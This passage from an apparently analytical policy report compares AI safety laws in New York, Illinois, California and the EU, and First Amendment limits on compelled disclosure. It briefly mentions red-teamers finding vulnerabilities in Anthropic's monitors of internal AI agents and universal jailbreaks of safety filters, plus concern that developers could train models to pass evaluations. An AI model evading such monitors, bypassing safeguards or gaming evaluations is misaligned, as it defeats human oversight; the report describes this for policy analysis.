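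State officials also lost access to some information. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the attorney general could originally have read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Under the final Act, as in California, the developer doesn't have to show anyone the unredacted version. The National Law Review also described a ban on retaliating against employees who report dangers, but the final Act has none, so staff in New York would have to rely on other laws.

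### The New York office and its powers

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The law's final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges.

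A large developer must register before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, by filing a disclosure statement that lists its trading names, offices, three contact people and main owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, or who did so in the past five years. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change, and the office publishes a list of developers that have filed.

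The Act's registration rule takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Since a developer needs a current statement on that day, it would in practice have to file earlier. Some accounts say registration starts in November 2026, but the Act contains no such date.

The office can fine a developer US$1,000 a day for failing to register or for leaving false information uncorrected. That comes to US$365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above US$500 million. The fees that registered developers pay to share the office's running costs may matter more, because they should make the office less dependent on the state budget for its staff.

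Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the office, compared with 15 days in California. If the Hugging Face break-in had counted and the 72 hours had started when OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, the report would have been due on 24 July instead of 5 August. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second test makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal decision. But like California's rule, this one gives more time to a developer that monitors its models badly.

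The Act doesn't clearly give the office the power to send a named developer a list of questions, as eSafety can in Australia. Each developer's contact person must receive the office's inquiries, but the Act sets no deadline or penalty for answering them. The office can make rules, and it may consider requiring further reports where they would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information gathered after an incident and copies of safety frameworks.

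This power could fix some of the template's weaknesses. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as they must in California. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what developers should disclose about these models. They suggest, for example, the share of changes to a developer's training process that a human expert reviews, and how long models work without human direction. New York's office could require such disclosures without new legislation.

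New York's wording on frameworks is also slightly stricter. The two states require frameworks to cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. But California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework that satisfies California might fall short in New York.

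The office's weakness is that it controls few of the penalties. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, missing an incident-reporting deadline or making a false statement. The office receives the reports but only has to consider passing them on. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) described the stakes as "modest" and the department's role as narrower than the bill's sponsors had wanted.

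### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The registration requirement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

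| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
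| Maximum penalty per violation | US$1 million | US$1 million, then US$3 million | US$1 million, then US$3 million |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |

The audit rule applies only to large frontier developers. A company that later passes the US$500 million revenue threshold has 90 days before the rule applies to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance with one section, which covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for employees are in other sections, so an auditor would examine how a developer handles incidents only as far as its framework describes this.

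Auditors must show that they are competent, which includes having experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could therefore qualify. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's results.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying to protect secrets.

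After the audit, the auditor writes a report on whether the developer "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest, name everyone who worked on the audit and include the lead auditor's signature.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act allows the developer to redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, although nothing in the Act requires a developer to give them one. The attorney general might obtain one during an investigation under other powers.

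A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to US$1 million, or up to US$3 million for later violations. A bad audit result carries no penalty of its own, but failing to follow a safety framework does. If an auditor reports that a developer skipped a promised test, the attorney general therefore has initial evidence for a case. The Act contains no limited-use protection to prevent the report from being used this way.

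In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, SB 315 barely changes the size of the sanction but could greatly raise the chance of detection. It also gives developers more reason to write frameworks with few firm promises.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer must hire an auditor each year from January 2028, so the first public results may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

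### California's laws on auditors

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors can sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines this as an audit of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid financial, business or employment ties that could impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

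California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set out, by January 2028, how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization", a body with demonstrated skill in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing ways to measure them. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise and independence, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme "voluntary".

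The more ambitious 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected a company from civil liability for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. This is probably an improvement, because immunity would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

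### Compliance and adequacy

A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer did what its framework and the law required. A developer can pass one and still fail an *adequacy audit*, which checks whether the required steps are enough to keep the risk acceptably low.

Suppose a framework requires the developer to give every new model a virology test before release and to add special filters to any model that scores above 60%. A model scores 55%, and the developer releases it without the filters. A compliance auditor can check whether the test took place before the release, whether the developer tested the same model it later sold, whether 55% was the true score, and whether managers carried out the promised review. If so, the developer complied with the framework.

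The auditor still wouldn't know whether the model could help someone make a virus. The test might leave out the practical troubleshooting that matters most in a laboratory. The developer's staff might not have tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, or the 60% limit might be too high. Answering these questions requires a decision about how much risk is acceptable, as well as evidence about how test scores relate to real danger, and that evidence is scarce for catastrophic risks.

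Illinois requires a compliance audit. The auditor recommends ways for the developer to better ensure compliance, but the Act sets no minimum strength for safeguards. In the earlier example, the auditor would report a deviation by Developer A, which skipped the outside testing it had promised, but could report no deviations by Developer B, which had not promised any outside testing.

The audit could come close to judging whether a developer's safeguards work, because the auditor must check compliance with the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claims that its filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons, the auditor may have to examine the evidence for that claim. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cautious developer can avoid making precise claims.

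A compliance audit is still worth having. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders had only OpenAI's published documents to judge whether the company had followed its framework. An auditor could have read the internal test results and the records of the decision to release the model. The auditor would still have had to decide what the framework's disputed wording meant, and the Act doesn't specify how auditors should treat an ambiguous promise. Auditing may also improve conduct before the auditor arrives. Charnock and colleagues cite research which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

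Some testing already comes closer to an adequacy audit. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and US government testers, given non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, found "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen their protections. A review of documents would probably have missed these flaws. But such tests are better at proving that a safeguard fails than that it is good enough, because a tester who finds nothing in three weeks might have found a flaw with more time.

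According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for auditors to apply, with minimum standards based on what the law required and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. The final law dropped the commission and both sets of standards. In November 2026, Newsom's review recommended baseline safety standards. If the Legislature adopts them, they would fill much of this gap, because an auditor could then compare a developer's safeguards with standards the developer had not written.

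### Independence, access and skill

In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor each year. The Act prevents it from paying more for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor after a harsh one. The Act also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, or clearly stop an auditor from selling other services to the same company. The signed report, named staff and disclosure of conflicts give auditors a reputation to protect, which restrains them somewhat. But this works only if readers can tell a lenient audit from a good one, which is difficult when the developer has redacted the report.

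California's rules on conflicts of interest are broader, although legislators seem to have relaxed one of them. An early draft of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. A strict ban has drawbacks in a field this small, because many of the people able to audit a frontier developer may have worked for one or hope to.

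Developers worry that giving outsiders access will expose trade secrets or help attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish summaries and share sensitive details through the secure channels that auditors in other industries already use. METR's work supports this reply, since Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. But Anthropic gave that access voluntarily. The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to "materials", and a developer could argue that this means documents rather than the chance to attack a working system. Restrictions on notes and copies may also make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's reasoning later.

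The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed AB 1405, made the objection about skill most directly. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's witness told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that registering auditors without them would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". A supporter from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared the proposal to the audited accounts that businesses depend on.

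The comparison is only partly convincing. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules written by others, whereas an Illinois auditor will mostly check a developer against its own framework. Under the Act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which can guide how they gather and record evidence but not how they judge a test for dangerous biological capabilities. The Chamber's objection is therefore stronger against adequacy audits than against the compliance audits that Illinois requires, because a competent outsider can check whether a promised test took place without deciding whether it was the right test.

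Waiting for agreed standards would also have a drawback, since auditors may need to learn from real audits before they can write good standards. The two states' timetables leave little time to wait. Illinois's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, the same day as California's deadline for criteria on expert verifiers and up to a year before its register of auditors has to open.

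## The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for the most capable AI models. California mainly requires frontier developers to write and follow their own plans, but the EU legally requires them to limit severe risks and report on that work to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission can demand more information, test a model and impose fines.

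The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, amendments made in 2026 delayed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. The amendments did not delay the rules for the most capable models.

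### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. It classifies such a model as having *systemic risk* if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations.

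The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Ten thousand chips that would need 116 days to reach California's threshold would reach the EU's in under 12. The EU rules also have no revenue test, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the same duties as OpenAI.

A model that meets the threshold is only presumed to have such capabilities. Its developer can argue that it lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act, which partly addresses the worry that fixed thresholds go out of date. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will.

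*Systemic risk* is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must come from the model's advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

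Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act is less clear about models that a developer has not released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before being put on the market. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the rules cover the life cycle of models, as Arab48 reported in October 2026. On her reading, a developer would probably have to address the risks of testing a model it was preparing for release. A developer that never released the model might still argue that the Act did not apply.

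### The four duties

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented attempts to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other security threats.

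The duty to reduce risk goes furthest beyond the American laws. Under California's SB 53, a developer that never promised outside testing can't be penalised for skipping it. The EU's duty doesn't depend on what the developer promised, so the Commission could find that a developer had fully followed its own safety framework and still broken the law. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, *P₂* no longer depends on the developer's own plan.

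Article 55's drawback is that it does not specify how much risk a developer may leave in place. DIGI made a similar complaint about Australia's duty of care. The EU addresses this gap in Article 55 with a more detailed document that developers can choose to follow.

### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into documents

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and others, and it came out on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and developers who follow it produce two main documents.

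The first is a safety framework covering all the developer's models with systemic risk. The developer must explain how it identifies risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable, and chooses safeguards. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

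The developer then writes a *model report* for each model, normally before release. The report applies the framework to that model, giving the test results, the safeguards, and the reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The developer sends both documents, generally without redactions, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may get only a summary of them. In California, no official automatically sees the full version of a framework.

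The model report must also describe how the developer uses the model internally, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues, who quote this passage, point out that the Code, like SB 53, doesn't specify what a developer should disclose about internal use. A developer could therefore write that it uses a model "for coding and research" without revealing how long the model works unsupervised.

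Signatories must also report serious incidents by set deadlines. They must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody was hurt. A California official said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of it under the AI Act. The EU's duty to report breaches that hurt nobody may explain this difference, but OpenAI may also have reported the break-in as a precaution, so the notification does not prove that EU law required it.

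#### Are the frameworks good enough?

A signatory still sets its own limit on acceptable risk and has reason to keep it loose. Evidence from before the Commission could enforce the rules suggests that many developers set loose limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

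All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such language limits what a regulator can verify.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the companies could have promised much more without developing new methods.

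The Code addresses one of the widest gaps, which concerned responsibility for risk inside a company. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Under the Code, a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the process works. The framework must describe this division, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

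A vague framework is riskier for a developer in the EU than in California, because the Commission can decide that the framework doesn't satisfy Article 55 and ask for a better one.

### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. At the time, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

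A developer that refuses to sign the code still has all the same duties. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text of the Act in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. It can use different methods, but it has to persuade the Commission that they work, without being able to rely on a document that the Commission has already accepted as a suitable way to comply.

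The Act presumes that a developer complies with a duty if it follows a European standard covering it, but signing the Code creates no such presumption. The Commission can still investigate a signatory, though it must take commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission prefers to start with informal discussion and can use its formal powers where that is not enough. Its AI Office has held technical discussions with developers since 2025. Before the formal powers took effect, the Commission called these discussions a "first tool of choice" and said they would continue afterwards.

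**Requests for information.** Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can request any document that the Act requires a developer to prepare, and any other information needed to assess compliance. This works much like an Australian transparency notice. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer "shall supply" the information, and remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers answer for it. A scientific panel of 60 experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

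Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office test a model if the developer's answers to information requests are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Testing lets it check a developer's claims against the model itself, which eSafety did not do in its inquiry into companion chatbots.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains procedural rules that came into force in August, specifies what access the Commission can demand. Testers might send the model questions through an ordinary software interface, but they could also get access to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it, along with any access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

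Before August 2026, developers could choose whether to give such access. In May, OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The developer can offer its own solution, which the Commission can make legally binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this arrangement with EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their conduct to end an investigation without a formal finding against them.

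Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with US$1 million for a violation of SB 53.

The same maximum fine applies whether a developer breaks a safety duty, ignores a question, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the official text of Article 101 has no such limit. A developer therefore can't count on a lower maximum by staying silent, whereas a company under Australia's expectations risked a much smaller penalty for hiding evidence than for breaching an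 industry standard. The Commission must still consider the gravity and duration of each breach, so it might fine a developer less for a missing answer than for a dangerous model.

The Commission can impose a fine without first going to court, unlike eSafety, which needed more than two years to obtain a penalty against X Corp. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

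### Developers' objections to the procedural rules

In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA Europe criticised a draft of the procedural rules. The final regulation does not answer each point, but its text shows which ones the Commission accepted.

| CCIA Europe's objection to the draft | Final rule |
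|---|---|
| Access to weights, source code and everything employees can use is disproportionate | Access can still include all of these, but must suit the evaluation's objectives |
| Turning off records of the Commission's access would weaken security | The Commission can still require this, where necessary to protect the evaluation |
| Developers need at least four weeks, rather than 14 days, to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days |
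| Developers cannot formally object to an outside expert | Developers can submit reasoned concerns, and the Commission may end an appointment |
| The Commission should not appoint experts directly from its scientific panel | It still can |
| The Commission has no power to order emergency measures against a model | The power remains |
| A 50-page limit on replies is too strict for complex cases | The limit remains, but supporting annexes do not count towards it |

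Developers need access records to detect intruders, and Article 55 itself requires good security. But a developer that could read the testers' questions in them might train its model to pass that evaluation. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments that keep the records while protecting confidentiality. The final rule allows the Commission to turn off the records but doesn't require it to, so the Commission could use such environments instead.

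CCIA Europe's objection to emergency measures is legally more serious. The final rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act grants this power only over AI systems, meaning finished products, and that the Commission cannot give itself new powers through procedural rules. A court would have to settle the dispute if the Commission used the power.

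Blocking a model could disable many products that other companies have built on it, and nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But an investigation that takes months would be useless against a model that was about to help someone release a virus.

### Confidentiality

A developer can't refuse a request on the grounds that the answer contains trade secrets, but the Act obliges the Commission to keep those secrets confidential. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to mark the secrets in each document, justify each claim and provide a version without the secrets. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

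The Commission can still disclose a company's secret if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the company a week to object. If a developer accused of a breach needs another company's documents to defend itself, its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see unredacted copies, but its own employees can't. CCIA Europe thought this access was too broad for material such as source code, and wanted to limit it to those who needed to know.

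Confidentiality also weakens the incentive to avoid bad publicity, which Australia's expectations relied on. The Commission has less need to embarrass developers because it can fine them for weak safeguards, but outsiders may find it harder to judge whether the Commission is doing its job.

### Can a developer refuse to incriminate itself?

Neither Article 91 nor the 2026 procedural rules mention self-incrimination. The rule on it probably comes from competition law, where the Commission has questioned companies for decades. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Orrick, also draws lessons about the new powers from competition investigations.

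The leading case is *Orkem v Commission*, decided by the Court of Justice in 1989. The Commission suspected plastics producers of fixing prices and sent one of them, Orkem, a binding list of questions. The court held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help prove it broke the law. But the Commission can't force a company to admit the breach, because the Commission has to prove it. The court therefore allowed questions about the producers' meetings and who attended them, but struck down questions that would have required Orkem to admit taking part in a price-fixing agreement.

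If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, a developer would have to state which tests it ran, when, and what the scores were. It would also have to hand over an internal memo warning that a safeguard didn't work. It could probably refuse to answer a question such as "Did you fail to reduce this risk adequately?"

Individuals have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the court held that a person can stay silent if their answers might expose them to a punitive penalty. The AI Act's fines fall on developers, so employees would seldom need this protection.

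The right not to confess may give a developer little protection. The Act and the Code require it to record its test results, risk assessments and incidents, so the most damaging evidence will often be in documents that it must hand over. A developer that hasn't signed the Code also has to demonstrate compliance, which it can hardly do by staying silent. The EU still offers companies slightly more protection than Australia's Online Safety Act, which gave them none against self-incrimination. Neither system has a general limited-use protection to stop the regulator from using a company's answers to penalise it.

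### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August.

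The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some but not all developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
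- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at other developers had become public only weeks earlier, which may explain the focus on security. The answers to these questions can also reveal more than a published framework. For example, a developer might truthfully state in its framework that outsiders test its models, without mentioning that those testers get only a few days or can't see the results of the developer's own tests.

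The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The Act requires this summary for less capable models too.

#### Did companies have to answer?

The requests were headed "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion. In competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. It has to answer only if the Commission adopts a formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for certain AI systems.

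Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. It obliges the developer to answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for not answering, so the first requests were probably binding. The Commission still seems likely to give companies another chance, since Euractiv reports that it can send a new request if the first goes unanswered, before the company risks a fine.

#### What has happened since

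By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had announced no breaches. Arab48 reports that these replies concerned safety and security. Euractiv and Mondaq give the same figure for the copyright requests, so it is unclear how many companies answered the safety questions.

The AI Office has also set up other ways to learn about problems. Mätzler lists a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on another developer's model. These companies may notice a fault that the developer missed or left out of its report. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

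As of early December 2026, no fine or compelled evaluation under these rules was publicly known. The AI Office was still working out how to run some of its tests. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term presumably means placing evaluators inside the companies that develop the models.

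## X Corp. v. Bonta and the legal limits on compelled disclosure

The European Commission can send an AI developer a list of questions and fine it for not answering. An American state that did the same would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits *compelled speech* (statements the government forces a person or company to make) as well as censorship. Recent rulings suggest that a state can usually require a company to report facts about its own safety measures, but may not be able to require its opinion on how dangerous its products are.

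Most of these rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. They bind federal trial judges in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, but not judges in New York or Illinois.

### California's reports on content moderation

California's Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587) of 2022 applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least US$100 million. Each company had to post its terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. In each report, the company had to state whether its terms defined six categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled drugs. It also had to provide any definitions and policies it had for these categories, and the number of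 posts it had flagged and acted on in each. A company that omitted or misrepresented this information could be penalised up to US$15,000 per violation per day.

The law did not require companies to moderate content, so a company could comply by reporting that it had no policy on hate speech, just as it could satisfy an Australian notice by admitting to weak safeguards. X Corp., which was also disputing an Australian notice, sued in September 2023. A trial judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024.

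Judge Milan Smith's 2024 opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* depended on whether the reports were *commercial speech*, which gets weaker protection. Courts usually define this as speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, though they have extended it to related statements such as product warnings. Smith thought the AB 587 reports went too far beyond a transaction to count, because a company that defines hate speech or misinformation takes a position on a political controversy. The reports also weren't advertisements, and companies had no economic reason to write them.

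California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" The law required a company to report a policy only if it already had one, but that didn't help California's defense. On that reasoning, a state can't defend a compelled report merely by pointing out that the company chose the policy it must describe.

Since Smith did not regard the reports as commercial speech, California had to show that no narrower law would serve its purpose. He suggested that a law could require companies to disclose whether they moderated certain categories without defining them, or to publish a sample of removed posts. He did not decide whether these narrower laws would be constitutional. California had not argued that AB 587 could pass this test, so the opinion gives little guidance on how a better-defended law would fare.

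The court also left open whether California could require companies to explain how their automated moderation works, or how they respond to complaints, without reference to the six categories. Of the questions in AB 587, these most resemble what a regulator would ask an AI developer about its safeguards. Appeals courts had upheld general requirements of this kind in Texas and Florida under a lower standard, and Smith distinguished those laws because they did not single out controversial topics. However, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, points to *Volokh v. James*, in which a court had applied the strictest standard to a similar law.

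California settled in February 2025. It agreed to pay about US$345,000 towards X's legal fees and not to enforce the requirement to report on the six categories. The rest of AB 587 stayed in force, including the requirement to post terms of service.

### Three standards of review

A judge's first decision in these cases is often the most important one, because the standard of review largely determines who wins.

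| Standard | Compelled speech it applies to | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Most commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going much further than it needs to |
| The *Zauderer* test | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden |

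The third standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information because a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about its terms.

Lower courts have since applied *Zauderer* well beyond misleading advertisements, and its future is uncertain. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court "should reconsider *Zauderer*", according to AEI, a think tank. If the Court narrowed it, states would have to defend even simple factual disclosure requirements under a stricter test.

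### Forced opinions about harm

Less than three weeks before *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same three judges decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a technology industry group's challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The Act required a company to assess the risks to children in writing before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. The company had to consider whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce that risk. It had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request, and the state had to keep it confidential.

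The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. A company's view of which content might harm children is an opinion on a disputed subject, so *Zauderer* did not apply. California also required a plan to reduce the risk, which in effect recruited companies to censor lawful material. The court thought California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters, educated parents, or enforced existing criminal laws.

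This is a serious problem for any American state that wants to copy Australia, because the companion chatbot notices and the Digital Duty of Care's risk assessments both cover sexual and self-harm material. A state would face less legal risk if it asked about child sexual abuse material, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, or about how many safety staff a company employs.

The same ruling is less threatening to laws on catastrophic risk. The court remarked that requiring businesses to measure and report some other kinds of risk might raise no constitutional problem. It objected because California had asked about the risk of children seeing speech the state disliked. A report on whether thieves could steal a model's weights does not concern disfavoured speech. The First Amendment may therefore leave states more room to demand reports on catastrophic risks than on many content-based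 ones.

### Emissions figures and climate predictions

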